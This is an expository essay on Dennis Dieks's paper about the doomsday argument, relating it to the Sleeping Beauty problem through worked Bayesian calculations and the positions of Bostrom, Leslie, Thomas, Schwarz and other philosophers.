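# Dennis Dieks's "Reasoning about the Future: Doom and Beauty" and the doomsday argument

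## The doomsday argument, Sleeping Beauty and Dieks's paper

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. According to the argument, a person's early birth rank, or position in the order of all human births, is strong evidence that few humans will ever live. Anyone who accepts it should expect extinction sooner than they would from the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids. Dennis Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, replied that our ordinary probabilities already take account of when we live, so learning the date gives us no new reason to expect early extinction. He also connected the argument to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about memory loss, and held that an answer to the puzzle commits one to a verdict on the doomsday argument.

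### Two urns

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in heads is 0.5 thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization, under which your new credence in a hypothesis H after learning evidence E should equal your old credence in H given E. Statisticians call the old credence the prior and the new one the posterior.

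In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Nick Bostrom (1996) illustrates the rule with two urns. One holds ten balls numbered 1 to 10, the other holds a million balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and you do not know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. How confident should you now be that the left urn is the one with ten balls?

Before the draw your credence was 0.5. What changes it is the likelihood of the draw, meaning the probability of getting ball 7 if a given hypothesis is true. For the small urn the likelihood is 1/10 and for the large urn it is 1/1,000,000. Bayes' theorem, the piece of mathematics behind conditionalization, takes a simple form when one works with odds:

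posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

The prior odds were 1:1, and a draw from the small urn is 100,000 times as likely to produce ball 7 as a draw from the large one. The posterior odds are therefore 100,000:1, a credence of about 99.999% that the left urn holds ten balls.

Bostrom argues that the number drawn favours the small urn because it is more likely to come from that urn than from the large one. This answers the objection that any particular number is an unlikely draw from a large urn and that unlikely things happen all the time, since improbability alone is not evidence for either urn. The evidence would be just as strong if you learned only that the number was ten or less, which is certain with the small urn and has a chance of 1 in 100,000 with the large one. A number above ten would have proved that the urn was the large one, so a number of ten or less has to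 count in favour of the small one.

### From urns to birth ranks

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, credits the philosopher John Leslie with the first clear statement in print, in 1989. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993, which estimates how long a thing will last from how long it has lasted so far. Gott's version does not use prior evidence about the risks, and Bostrom rejects it partly for that reason. Dieks discusses Carter and Leslie's version.

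1. Take two rival hypotheses about how many humans there will ever have been. On Doom Soon humanity ends early, with a total of 200 billion people. On Doom Late it survives, perhaps spreads through the galaxy, and reaches 200 trillion.
2. Give each hypothesis a prior on the basis of ordinary evidence about nuclear war, pandemics and the like, leaving your own birth rank out of account. Suppose that this evidence supports 10% for Doom Soon and 90% for Doom Late.
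3. Work out how likely you were, on each hypothesis, to have the birth rank that you do have, which is somewhere around 60 billion.
4. Conditionalize on your birth rank.

In the urn case, the likelihoods came from drawing a ball at random. Nobody drew you from the set of all humans, so to get likelihoods for step 3, the argument needs a principle that treats your place in history as if it were a random draw. Bostrom named this principle the self-sampling assumption (SSA). According to SSA, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the actual observers in your reference class, the group of observers among whom you might have found yourself. SSA is a recommendation about which conditional credences to have. Bostrom and Ćirković stress in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003) that it does not rest on a physical lottery of souls.

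If the reference class is all N humans who ever live, SSA gives each birth rank a probability of 1/N. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) gives a rank of 60 billion a probability of 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion (Doom Soon), and 1 in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion (Doom Late). Your rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable on Doom Soon.

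The rest is arithmetic. The prior odds of Doom Soon against Doom Late are 1:9. Multiplying by 1,000 turns them into 1000:9, and 1000/1009 is about 99.1%. In full, with N for the total on Doom Soon:

P(Doom Soon, given the rank) = (0.1 × 1/N) ÷ (0.1 × 1/N + 0.9 × 1/(1000N)) = 0.1 ÷ 0.1009 ≈ 0.991

N cancels out, so the calculation does not depend on the exact population figures as long as their ratio is 1,000 and your rank is possible on both hypotheses. It does depend on the prior: if ordinary evidence had supported only 1% for Doom Soon, the posterior would be 91%, and from 0.1% it would be about 50%. Leslie therefore presents the argument as one for a shift in probability, and he regards it as a reason to work harder at reducing the dangers. Better safeguards would lower the prior and therefore the posterior.

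*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* describes a case halfway between urns and human history. A hundred cubicles are numbered on the outside, and a fair coin determines how many people are created. Heads creates one person in every cubicle, while tails creates people only in cubicles 1 to 10. You wake in a cubicle, open the door and see the number 7. By SSA, the chance of a number from 1 to 10 was 1 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so even odds become 10:1 for tails, or about 91%. This assumes that you should have thought heads and tails equally likely before you opened the door, even though heads creates ten times as many people.

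Some philosophers would dispute that starting point. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the form Bostrom and Ćirković discuss, the boost is proportional to the number of observers, so the odds of Doom Late against Doom Soon would rise by a factor of 1,000 before anyone considered their birth rank.

Step 2 is also open to question, because nobody making this calculation has spent years ignorant of the century and then found out. Bostrom's 1996 paper addresses this with a thought experiment from Leslie. You sit in an isolation chamber with amnesia, unaware of your birth rank, and have some credence that few people will ever live and some that many will. A rank too high for the first hypothesis would refute it, so when you learn that your rank is low, you must raise your credence in that hypothesis, exactly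 as with the urns. Bostrom argued there that it doesn't matter whether real people have known the date all along, only whether they have drawn the full consequences of knowing it.

By 2002 Bostrom was more cautious about the thought experiment. It works against someone who resists the argument only if there is a possible situation in which that person does not know their birth rank and would consider the argument's priors and likelihoods rational. Learning their birth rank must then leave them with the evidence they actually have. Bostrom could not say whether such a situation is conceivable, and called this a loose end to which sceptics may cling. In the running example, the requirement means that 10% is the right credence in Doom Soon even for someone with no idea of the date, which Dieks denies.

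### How far the argument moved Leslie

A jump from 10% to 99.1% is far bigger than any Leslie reported. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, an article for Times Higher Education, wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at only about 5%, and that the doomsday argument led him to raise it to 40%. He called the 5% a "guesstimate" and based it on a survey of dangers from nuclear and biological weapons to high-energy physics.

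That shift changes the odds from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of roughly 13. Yet in the same article Leslie contrasts a future in which about one in ten of all humans are alive today with one in which the share is perhaps one in 10,000. That is a ratio of 1,000, which would raise a prior of 5% to 98%, the figure Bostrom obtains from the same prior.

Leslie gives no calculation for the 40%, but a shift of this size is not absurd. "No extinction within five centuries" includes futures in which humanity dies out in the sixth century from now, with a total population not much above that of Doom Soon. Our birth rank is far less surprising in these shorter futures than in galactic ones, so including them reduces the shift towards Doom Soon. Suppose that 15% of the credence in surviving five centuries goes to futures with twice as many people as Doom Soon, and the other 85% to futures with 1,000 times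 as many. The 5% prior for Doom Soon then rises to about 41%. The two-hypothesis calculation shows the mechanism well, but its result of 99.1% is so high largely because it leaves out intermediate futures.

Leslie did not hold firmly to 40% either. His book *The End of the World* was due out the month after the article. In a review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), Ronald Bracewell quotes Leslie as inclined to put the chance of surviving five centuries "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That leaves a risk of 30%, which multiplies the odds of extinction by about 8 if the starting point was still 5%. Bracewell complained that Leslie had sidestepped standard actuarial methods and instead told readers what he felt inclined to say. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, still thought that humans may well have "a good chance" of getting through the next five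 centuries. No formula produced these numbers, so they are best read as one careful person's judgement, influenced by the argument.

### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem is similar in structure to the doomsday argument, though it has nothing to do with extinction. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, reports that the name came from Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the version with named days, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, she cannot tell from her experience which day it is. The problem is what her credence in heads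 should then be.

The two standard answers are 1/2, which was her credence on Sunday, and 1/3, which is the proportion of wakings that would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. Philosophers call those who defend the first answer halfers and those who defend the second thirders.

Suppose the researchers later tell Beauty that it is Monday. Halfers disagree about what her credence in heads should then be, and the question matters for Dieks. Lewisian halfers, who follow the philosopher David Lewis, conditionalize on the news and raise their credence above 1/2. Double halfers do not conditionalize in the ordinary way on news of this kind, and they keep their credence at 1/2.

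| Position | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The dispute continues. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) says that most published positions are thirder and offers a new argument against the Lewisian view, though defences of that view appeared as recently as 2025.

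The Sleeping Beauty problem resembles the doomsday argument in its second question. Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, much as there are few birth ranks under Doom Soon and many under Doom Late. She wakes on Monday however the coin lands, just as someone has a birth rank of 60 billion under either hypothesis about humanity. Learning that it is Monday therefore corresponds to learning that one lives early.

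### Dieks's paper

Dieks is a philosopher of physics at Utrecht University. Physicists know him for the no-cloning theorem of 1982, a proof that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, which William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek found independently in the same year. He criticised the doomsday argument in a 1992 article and again in *The Probability of Doom* (Dieks 2001), a preprint posted in April 2001 on the philosophy of science repository PhilSci-Archive. There he called the argument "formally valid, but ineffective" because it relates prior to posterior probabilities correctly but leaves open what values either should have.

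The 2001 abstract does not mention Sleeping Beauty. The problem first appears in the revision, *Reasoning About the Future*, which Dieks (2005) deposited in January 2005 as a new version of the same item. In the revision's abstract, he also explicitly denies that the reasoning relies on SIA. The philosophy journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2007 (volume 156, pages 427 to 439) in an issue on *Bayesian epistemology* edited by Stephan Hartmann and Luc Bovens (2007).

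In the published paper, Dieks argues that when we use the probabilities of science to predict the future, we rely on knowing that we live now, a certain time before the events in question. If we forgot the date, our credences about doom ought to change drastically, and learning the date again would cancel the change. The doomsday argument describes such shifts correctly, but we can learn the probabilities themselves only from experience. Dieks applies essentially the same analysis to Sleeping Beauty. He concludes that thirders should find the doomsday argument ineffective, whereas halfers should agree that doom is imminent, and that the halfers are wrong.

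## How Dieks answers the doomsday calculation

The doomsday calculation starts from an ordinary estimate, 10% for Doom Soon in the running example, and treats it as the credence of someone who has not yet considered their birth rank. Dieks objects that ordinary estimates already take into account when we live, because we rely on that knowledge whenever we use a probability to predict something. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction in the next few centuries at 10% has used the date, since without it they could not tell which centuries come next.

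A credence is dated here if the person who holds it knows when they live, and undated if it is the credence they should have after forgetting when they live. Anyone who knows the year also knows roughly what their birth rank is, because they can estimate that some 60 billion people came before them. So for Dieks, the 10% is a dated credence, but the doomsday calculation needs an undated one.

### Forgetting the date and learning it again

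The following calculation uses the figures of the running example to reconstruct Dieks's claim that learning the date again cancels the effect of forgetting it. All odds are for Doom Soon against Doom Late. By Bayes' theorem,

dated odds = undated odds × P(date | Doom Soon) ÷ P(date | Doom Late)

The doomsayer puts 1:9 in the place of the undated odds. If 1:9 is really the dated figure, we have to solve for the undated one:

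undated odds = dated odds × P(date | Doom Late) ÷ P(date | Doom Soon)

Under SSA, our date is 1,000 times as probable if Doom Soon is true as if Doom Late is true. Forgetting the date therefore divides the odds of Doom Soon by 1,000, from 1:9 to 1:9000, which is a credence of about 0.011%. Learning the date again multiplies the odds by 1,000, returning them to 1:9.

| | Credence in Doom Soon without the date | With the date |
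|---|---|---|
| The 10% is undated (doomsayer) | 10% | 99.1% |
| The 10% is dated (Dieks) | 0.011% | 10% |

Forgetting the date makes you much more hopeful because it adds far more places you might occupy under Doom Late than under Doom Soon. While you know your rank, each hypothesis leaves you only one possible place, as person number 60 billion out of either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Once you forget, you could be anyone. There are then 200 billion possible places under Doom Soon and 200 trillion under Doom Late, and nearly all the Doom Late places come after the point at which Doom Soon would have ended the species. If every place you can no longer rule out gets as much weight as the one you used to know you were in, the odds of 1:9 become 1 × 200 billion to 9 × 200 trillion, which is 1:9000 again. Critics think this weighting relies on SIA, though Dieks says that the change follows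 without it.

The same cancellation occurs in a case that doesn't involve extinction. Bostrom describes a washing machine that is equally likely to stop at any moment in the hour after you start it. If you find it still running after 15 minutes, the chance that it will still be running at 45 minutes is one third, because the stopping time is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining 45 minutes and only the last 15 come after that point.

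Bostrom uses the machine to make a point about reference classes, but it can also illustrate Dieks's claim if we add some forgetting. Suppose you picked the moment of your visit at random from the hour, then forgot what the clock said while you could still hear the machine running. A random visit is more likely to catch a long run than a short one, so your credence that the machine will last past 45 minutes should rise to about 44%. When you look at the clock again and see that 15 minutes have passed, your credence returns to one third. That figure already takes the clock reading into account, so someone who then lowered it because 15 minutes is early in a long run would be counting the reading twice.

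The model differs from our own case because a visitor can arrive after the machine has stopped, whereas nobody can be alive after human extinction. The model therefore shows how the cancellation works, but it does not prove that our case has the same structure.

### Valid but ineffective

In both rows of the table, learning the date multiplies the odds by 1,000. Given SSA, the doomsday argument establishes that factor, but it gives no reason to prefer either row. This is why, in 2001, Dieks called the argument formally valid but ineffective and dismissed it as a "rather trivial mathematical exercise".

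Dieks can accept that someone who had lost track of the date, and who regarded themselves as an arbitrary member of the human race, should become more confident of Doom Soon on learning that the year is 2001. He can also accept the conditional probabilities that SSA supplies. But he rejects using an everyday estimate as the prior, as though the person who made it did not know the date. The doomsayer in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* does this when updating a "rosy prior" of 5% to 98%.

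The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his blog post *Reasoning about doom*, considers a prior that really is undated. It belongs to someone who begins with no information and thinks every total population from 1 to 10^100 equally likely. After this person learns their birth rank, the probability of each total that is still possible is inversely proportional to its size. A total of 100 billion is then 1,000 times as probable as a total of 100 trillion, as the doomsayer would expect. But there are vastly more large totals than small ones, and with a rank of 60 billion the probability that humanity ends before its 200 billionth birth is only about 0.6%. Doom is therefore still unlikely, despite the enormous shift towards smaller totals. Nobody should adopt this flat prior as a forecast, but it shows that we can infer little about the final probability of doom from the size of the shift.

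In an annotation on the archive page *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom explains the 2001 verdict as the observation that one can adjust the prior probabilities until the posteriors "come out normal". His arithmetic is correct, but the word "adjust" makes the undated credence sound like the natural starting point. For Dieks, these probabilities can only be based on experience, which we gather while knowing roughly when we live. The evidence therefore supports the dated credence, and the undated credence must be set to be consistent with it.

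### The amnesia chamber

Dieks most needs to answer the objection from Leslie's isolation chamber, a thought experiment that Bostrom developed further in 1996. In Bostrom's version, the person in the chamber starts with even odds between Doom Soon and Doom Late. With the population figures of the running example, learning that their rank is low enough to fit either hypothesis then divides the odds of Doom Late by 1,000. Someone who refused to shift towards Doom Soon would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

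Real people have never sat in the chamber, but Bostrom argued that before they heard of the doomsday argument, they presumably had not taken their date "fully into account" either, because they had not realised that it could be evidence for early extinction. He concluded that they should do so now.

People sometimes overlook the bearing of facts they know well, so someone who knows the date may still not have used it properly. A doctor may know for weeks where a patient had been travelling before learning that a certain disease is common there, and should change the diagnosis on the day he learns it.

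Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Doomsday Example*, a message to an email discussion list, turned the objection into a test. Someone who forgot the exact hour of their birth would spread their credence over the possible hours, and on learning the hour again they should return to the credences they had before forgetting it. If they don't, they had failed to take account of some effect, and the doomsday argument is supposed to reveal such an effect. Robin Hanson (1998) replied under the same subject line that Bostrom would have to do much better at showing that there was any mismatch. Hanson thought that Dieks, in the 1992 article, had done a reasonable job of working out what a person with amnesia should believe.

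Dieks's figures pass this test because they go from 10% to 0.011% and back to 10%. The doomsayer's figures fail it. Someone who holds a credence of 10% today and still holds it in the chamber ends up at 99.1% after learning the date. Bostrom infers from the mismatch that today's 10% was careless. One could equally infer that 10% was the wrong credence to have in the chamber, since the test shows only that one of the two figures has to change.

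The chamber example shows that learning an early rank must raise one's credence in Doom Soon. Dieks agrees, since his own credence rises from 0.011% to 10%. He and Bostrom disagree about what the credence should be before one learns the rank. Bostrom stipulates that credence by making the two hypotheses equally probable inside the chamber, so the example does not settle the disagreement either.

In a second message, Bostrom (1998) argued that most people had never held the prior Dieks needed. He took that prior to rest on SIA, which would make it certain that the universe is infinite unless that is impossible, and hardly anyone had believed this. He is surely right that no forecaster began at 0.011% and multiplied the odds by 1,000. But an estimate can depend on a fact even if nobody first made an estimate without it. An actuary who calculates the chance that a 40-year-old will die within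 ten years uses the client's age, even if the actuary never had a figure for a client of unknown age. People's past beliefs about the size of the universe are weak evidence about what they ought to believe after forgetting the century, a question most of them had never considered.

### Which estimates contain the date?

The charge of neglect therefore has to be judged separately for each estimate. Suppose that an asteroid big enough to end humanity hits the Earth once in 100 million years on average. Someone could know this rate without knowing what century it is. To turn it into a risk of 1 in 100,000 over the next thousand years, a forecaster has to add that humanity is still here and that the thousand years begin now. This closely fits Dieks's claim, since using the rate to make a prediction requires the date.

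Mark Greenberg (1999) made a similar point earlier in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books. He noted that the priors in the doomsday argument draw on everything we know about the species, including how long it has survived so far. Both hypotheses therefore start from the present and exclude the possibility that humanity died out in, for example, the Middle Ages. Ronald Pisaturo (2009), in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, argues that the mistake is to confuse total with future longevity. The doomsayer applies Bayes' theorem to hypotheses about how long humanity will last in total, but uses priors for how much longer it will last.

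Greenberg's observation about survival does not fully establish Dieks's conclusion, because a doomsayer can reply to it. Someone in the amnesia chamber could learn from a history book that humanity got past its 60 billionth birth, without learning whether that birth was recent or a million years ago. Survival to that point is certain on both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds between them. An estimate can therefore account for humanity's survival so far without accounting for the estimator's own place in history, which drives the doomsday shift.

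The reply is much harder to defend when the estimate is a good one. In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Robert Northcott imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid a few days away and calculate a probability of 0.5 that it will hit the Earth and kill everyone. Northcott assumes that the doomsday argument would lower this probability, because it leads us to expect humanity to last more than a few days. But the two-hypothesis calculation would raise it. If the alternative to 60 billion people is 200 trillion, even odds become about 3,333 to 1 in favour of a collision. Either change is hard to accept. If a second asteroid were approaching Mars on an equally uncertain path, we would have to assign the two collisions different probabilities merely because one would kill us.

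The astronomers' 0.5 is clearly a dated credence, since it comes from observing an asteroid that is approaching now. Most estimates of extinction risk are much vaguer, but Northcott argues that this vagueness does not justify the doomsayer in revising them. An estimate of a coin's bias from ten tosses is less secure than one from a hundred, but that is no reason to depart from the ten-toss estimate.

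Northcott leaves the doomsayer one option, which is to use doomsday reasoning to set the probabilities before considering any empirical evidence. This reverses Leslie's order, in which the ordinary estimate comes first. The doomsayer would then have to revise the result using everything we know about volcanoes, asteroids and wars, and Northcott suspects that this evidence would outweigh the doomsday reasoning. A prior set before all evidence would certainly be undated, but it would no longer be the 10% with which the doomsayer began.

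A guess about nuclear war falls between the rate and the approaching asteroid. Anyone who bases it on present arsenals, present governments and the near misses since 1945 has used the date at every step, and could hardly make the guess without knowing the century. Leslie's 5% came from a survey of dangers of this kind, so on Dieks's account he should have left it at 5%. But people also form pessimistic or optimistic views for other reasons, such as a general conviction that technological species seldom last. That is a belief about whole histories, and it contains no information about where we are in one. Someone whose 10% came entirely from such a conviction would have an undated credence, and the doomsday argument would have some force against it.

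The hardest case for Dieks is one where the estimate seems to have nothing to do with time. Schwarz imagines a device that will destroy all humans if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will otherwise ensure that they survive among the planets for millions of years. Nobody has been able to measure the digit. A credence of 1/2 that it is even seems right whether or not you know the date, but you cannot keep 1/2 in both situations and also conditionalize as SSA requires. Both the doomsayer's view and Dieks's therefore require strangely high confidence about an unmeasured constant in one of the situations. If survival means 1,000 times as many people, a doomsayer who starts at 1/2 in the amnesia chamber becomes 99.9% sure that the digit is even on learning the date. Someone who follows Dieks has a credence of 1/2 now, but must hold that a person in the chamber should be 99.9%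 sure the digit is odd.

Teruji Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives a principled reason for choosing the second option when the probabilities are known chances. David Lewis's Principal Principle is the rule that credences should usually match known chances, such as 1/2 for a fair coin. Thomas argues that the rule has to apply directly to people who know who and when they are, because everyone who ordinarily uses it is in that position. A version that applied only to people with no idea of their place in the world would be useless for predicting coin tosses or extinction.

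In Thomas's example, humanity has a 1/2 chance of ending with 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance of reaching 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. On his principle, your credence in early doom should be 1/2 after you learn this, and your earlier credence is explained by that one, as Dieks's answer requires. Before learning your rank, you should have favoured late doom by a million to one. Thomas calls that confidence ridiculous, but no more ridiculous than having essentially no information about your own place in the world. He adds that real people do have such information, even if they have never heard of birth ranks. If they know that early and late doom differ only over some future catastrophe, they have already ruled out being born after it, so learning their exact rank should make little or no difference.

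## What Sleeping Beauty's answer implies about doomsday

Thirders treat Sleeping Beauty much as Thomas treats extinction. They use the credence of someone who knows the date to derive the credence of someone who doesn't. Lewisian halfers reason in the opposite direction.

In the comparison with doomsday, heads corresponds to Doom Soon and tails to Doom Late. Monday corresponds to an early birth rank and Tuesday to a late one, which nobody has on Doom Soon. Widstam (2020) credits the comparison to Dieks in a master's thesis, *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty*, and supposes that either one person or two ever live, to match Beauty's one or two awakenings.

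The formula from the doomsday calculation then applies to Beauty:

odds of heads given Monday = odds of heads on waking × P(Monday | heads) ÷ P(Monday | tails)

Beauty's waking is certain to be on Monday if the coin landed heads, but the probability is only 1/2 if it landed tails, because she can't tell her two wakings apart. Learning that it is Monday therefore doubles the odds of heads, just as learning a birth rank of 60 billion multiplied the odds of Doom Soon by 1,000. If Beauty conditionalizes, her credence in heads on waking determines her credence given Monday, and vice versa. To have a credence of 1/2 given Monday, she needs a credence of 1/3 (odds of 1:2) on waking. If her credence on waking is 1/2, it rises to 2/3 (odds of 2:1) when she learns that it is Monday.

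### Elga's argument and Lewis's

Elga begins with what Beauty's credence in heads should be if she learns on Monday that it is Monday. The researchers need the result of the toss only on Monday night, when they decide whether to wake her again, so they may as well toss the coin then. She would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as probable as "tails and Monday", which is as probable as "tails and Tuesday" because the two wakings feel the same. Only one of these three equally probable possibilities includes heads, so her credence in heads on waking, before she learns the day, should be 1/3.

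Lewis starts from Beauty's credence on Sunday, when she rightly gives heads 1/2. She already knows that she will wake during the experiment whichever way the coin lands, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin and no reason to change her credence. It should still be 1/2 when she wakes and rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

Lewis accepted that this gives Beauty a credence of 2/3 in heads for a fair coin not yet tossed. The Principal Principle, his rule for matching credences to known chances, makes an exception for people with special information about the future, such as news from an oracle. Lewis held that Beauty has such information once she knows the day, because she has learned something about the future, "namely that she is not now in it".

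Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, finds a gap in each argument. Elga's argument requires the Principal Principle to apply to someone who has just learned the day, which Lewis denies. Lewis allows information about Beauty's position in time to affect her credence in heads on Monday, but does not explain why her credence could not also have been affected when she woke, by the information that she was now in the experiment rather than on the Sunday before it.

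Both answers also look bad if tails leads to a million further wakings. A thirder then wakes with a credence in heads of 1 in 1,000,002. A Lewisian halfer wakes with a credence of 1/2 but, on learning that it is Monday, becomes as confident of heads as the thirder was of tails.

### Dieks's two conditionals

The match with doomsday is exact if we give Beauty the numbers of the running example. The coin then has a 10% chance of heads, and tails leads to 1,000 wakings. A thirder who learns that this is the first day should have a credence of 10% in heads, the known chance, so she must have had odds of 1:9000 on heads when she woke. A Lewisian halfer has a credence of 10% in heads when she wakes and 99.1% after learning that it is the first day.

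Dieks and the doomsayer gave these same figures for extinction. Dieks concludes that thirders should find the doomsday argument ineffective, because they already hold that someone who knows the day should match their credence to the chance, and that the credence of someone who doesn't know the day should follow from that. He also concludes that halfers should agree that doom is imminent, because they apply an ordinary probability to someone who has lost track of time and then update it on an early date.

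Dieks thinks that halfers are wrong, and his analysis of extinction suggests why. Beauty knows what day it is when she assigns a credence of 1/2 to heads on Sunday, but she no longer knows this when she wakes. If forgetting the date should change our credences about extinction, it should also change hers about the coin, and Lewis's premise that nothing relevant has happened since Sunday would be false.

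"Doom is imminent" is a little strong even for Lewisian halfers, since a thousandfold shift does not by itself make doom likely.

### Halfers whose credence does not move

The second conclusion has a larger gap, because double halfers have a credence of 1/2 both before and after they learn that it is Monday. Carried over to extinction, their view leaves the ordinary estimate unchanged as well:

| Position | Credence in Doom Soon without the date | With the date |
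|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 0.011% | 10% |
| Lewisian halfer | 10% | 99.1% |
| Double halfer | 10% | 10% |

A double halfer can therefore reject the doomsday argument without being a thirder, by starting from 10% but denying that learning the date multiplies the odds by 1,000. Dieks accepts the multiplication and instead denies that 10% is the right starting point.

Bostrom's hybrid model is a version of this view. On waking, Beauty gives 1/2 to "heads and Monday" and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings, so being awake does not favour tails. If she then learned that it was Monday, ordinary conditionalization would raise her credence in heads to 2/3. Bostrom argues against this update with a case in which the researchers toss a fair coin ten times and wake Beauty only once if every toss lands heads, but on a million days otherwise. On the first day they tell her the date and offer her a bet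 that wins $1,000 if all ten tosses land heads and loses $100,000 if any lands tails. The chance of ten heads is less than one in a thousand, but a Lewisian halfer would put it at 99.8% and expect to gain nearly $800 by accepting. Bostrom says that accepting would be crazy.

The hybrid model seems to violate conditionalization. Bostrom replies that we have misdescribed what Beauty learns. He divides her life into stages and treats the stage at which she doesn't know the day as distinct from the later one at which she does. She learns that she is now at a stage at which she knows it is Monday. On waking, she gave that zero credence, because she knew that she didn't know the day. The conditional probability is therefore undefined, so she doesn't violate conditionalization. There is one such stage whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her credence in heads at that stage should be 1/2.

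This reply is ingenious, but it would apply whenever people learn something, because they always pass from a stage that lacks the information to one that has it. Nobody wants to suspend conditionalization every time. Bostrom says the change of stage usually makes no difference and that Sleeping Beauty is a special case, but the main reason he gives for treating it as special is that the alternatives have bad consequences.

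A bookmaker can also exploit the model. On waking, Beauty accepts a bet that pays her $10 if it is Monday and the coin lands heads, and costs her $20 if it is Monday and the coin lands tails. This bet is fair given her credences. Once she knows that it is Monday, she accepts an even bet of $15 on tails, and so loses $5 however the coin lands. Bostrom answers that Beauty can refuse the first bet without changing her credence, and should, because the bookmaker would have to offer it twice if the coin landed tails. But no money changes hands on Tuesday, so it is hard to see why a second offer should give her a reason to refuse. Bostrom calls his defence of the model tentative.

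In *Too clever by halving* (2024), Button, Rothschild and Spectre offer two arguments against halfers of every kind. The first argument adds a second coin, which decides whether the researchers wake Beauty on Monday or Tuesday if the original coin lands heads. If the original coin lands tails, they wake her on both days as before. The day of the single waking should make no difference, so halfers must still give heads 1/2 on waking. But if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she can rule out heads with a Tuesday waking. On Sunday, her credences were 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for each of the two heads cases. Ruling out one heads case leaves 1/4 for heads against 1/2 for tails, so her credence in heads should become 1/3. By symmetry, it should also be 1/3 if she learns that it is Tuesday. She knows that it is one day or the other, so her credence in heads should be 1/3 even before she learns which.

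This is most damaging to double halfers. Their usual updating rule first adjusts credences about what the world is like, then divides them among the days. It gives 1/2 before Beauty knows which day it is and 1/3 once she knows, whichever day it is. A Lewisian halfer wakes with credence 1/4 in each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday, and so conditionalizes to 1/2 on either day. Lewisian halfers must reject the calculation from the Sunday credences to resist the argument, but their view can be consistent.

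The second argument uses 40,000 coins, each tossed twice. Beauty is now awake on both days, and her memory of Monday is erased in between. If a coin's first toss lands heads, a screen shows its number on one of the two days, and the second toss decides which. On either day about 10,000 numbers will appear and about 30,000 will not, and roughly a third of the coins whose numbers are missing will have landed heads first. If a randomly chosen coin's number is missing, Beauty's credence that its first toss landed heads should clearly be about 1/3. Button and colleagues argue that the other 39,999 coins are irrelevant to this one, so halfers should also say 1/3 when there is only one coin. Double halfers can reply that the other coins are relevant. But with only two coins, their rule sets Beauty's credence in heads for the first coin at 3/7 if neither number appears, and at 1/3 if only the second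 coin's number does. The two coins are independent, so it is hard to believe that one could bear on the other in this way.

Button and colleagues list ten authors who recommend double halfing, so it is not a fringe view. Its problems still matter for Dieks, because a halfer who gives it up for Lewis's view must again accept the doomsday shift.

### Schwarz's defence and Ackermans's reply

The most developed recent defence of Lewis's answer is Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025). Schwarz judges a credence by its accuracy, a score for how close it comes to the truth. On Sunday, Beauty chooses the credence in heads to wake up with that has the best expected score. If the coin lands tails, she will wake with that credence twice, so she has to decide how to combine the two scores. Adding them favours 1/3. Schwarz averages them, which gives the heads waking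 a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking a weight of 1/4, so the best credence is 1/2. After Beauty learns that it is Monday, the best credence in heads is 2/3.

Schwarz defends averaging with the case of Fred, who falls asleep on his home planet. A machine scans and destroys his body, then rebuilds him on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two if it lands tails. If we added the scores, Fred should wake up favouring tails by two to one. Schwarz objects that, by the same reasoning, anyone who took seriously a physical theory on which people constantly split into copies should become ever more confident of it without receiving any relevant evidence.

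Schwarz nevertheless agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. He distinguishes what her present evidence supports from what she should believe, given her earlier beliefs and the threat of memory loss. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) defends this distinction with a different case, in which you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and switch it on. Your evidence may now be neutral about which of the two you are, but Schwarz argues that you should remain confident that you are the ordinary person, because you learned nothing you had thought relevant to the question.

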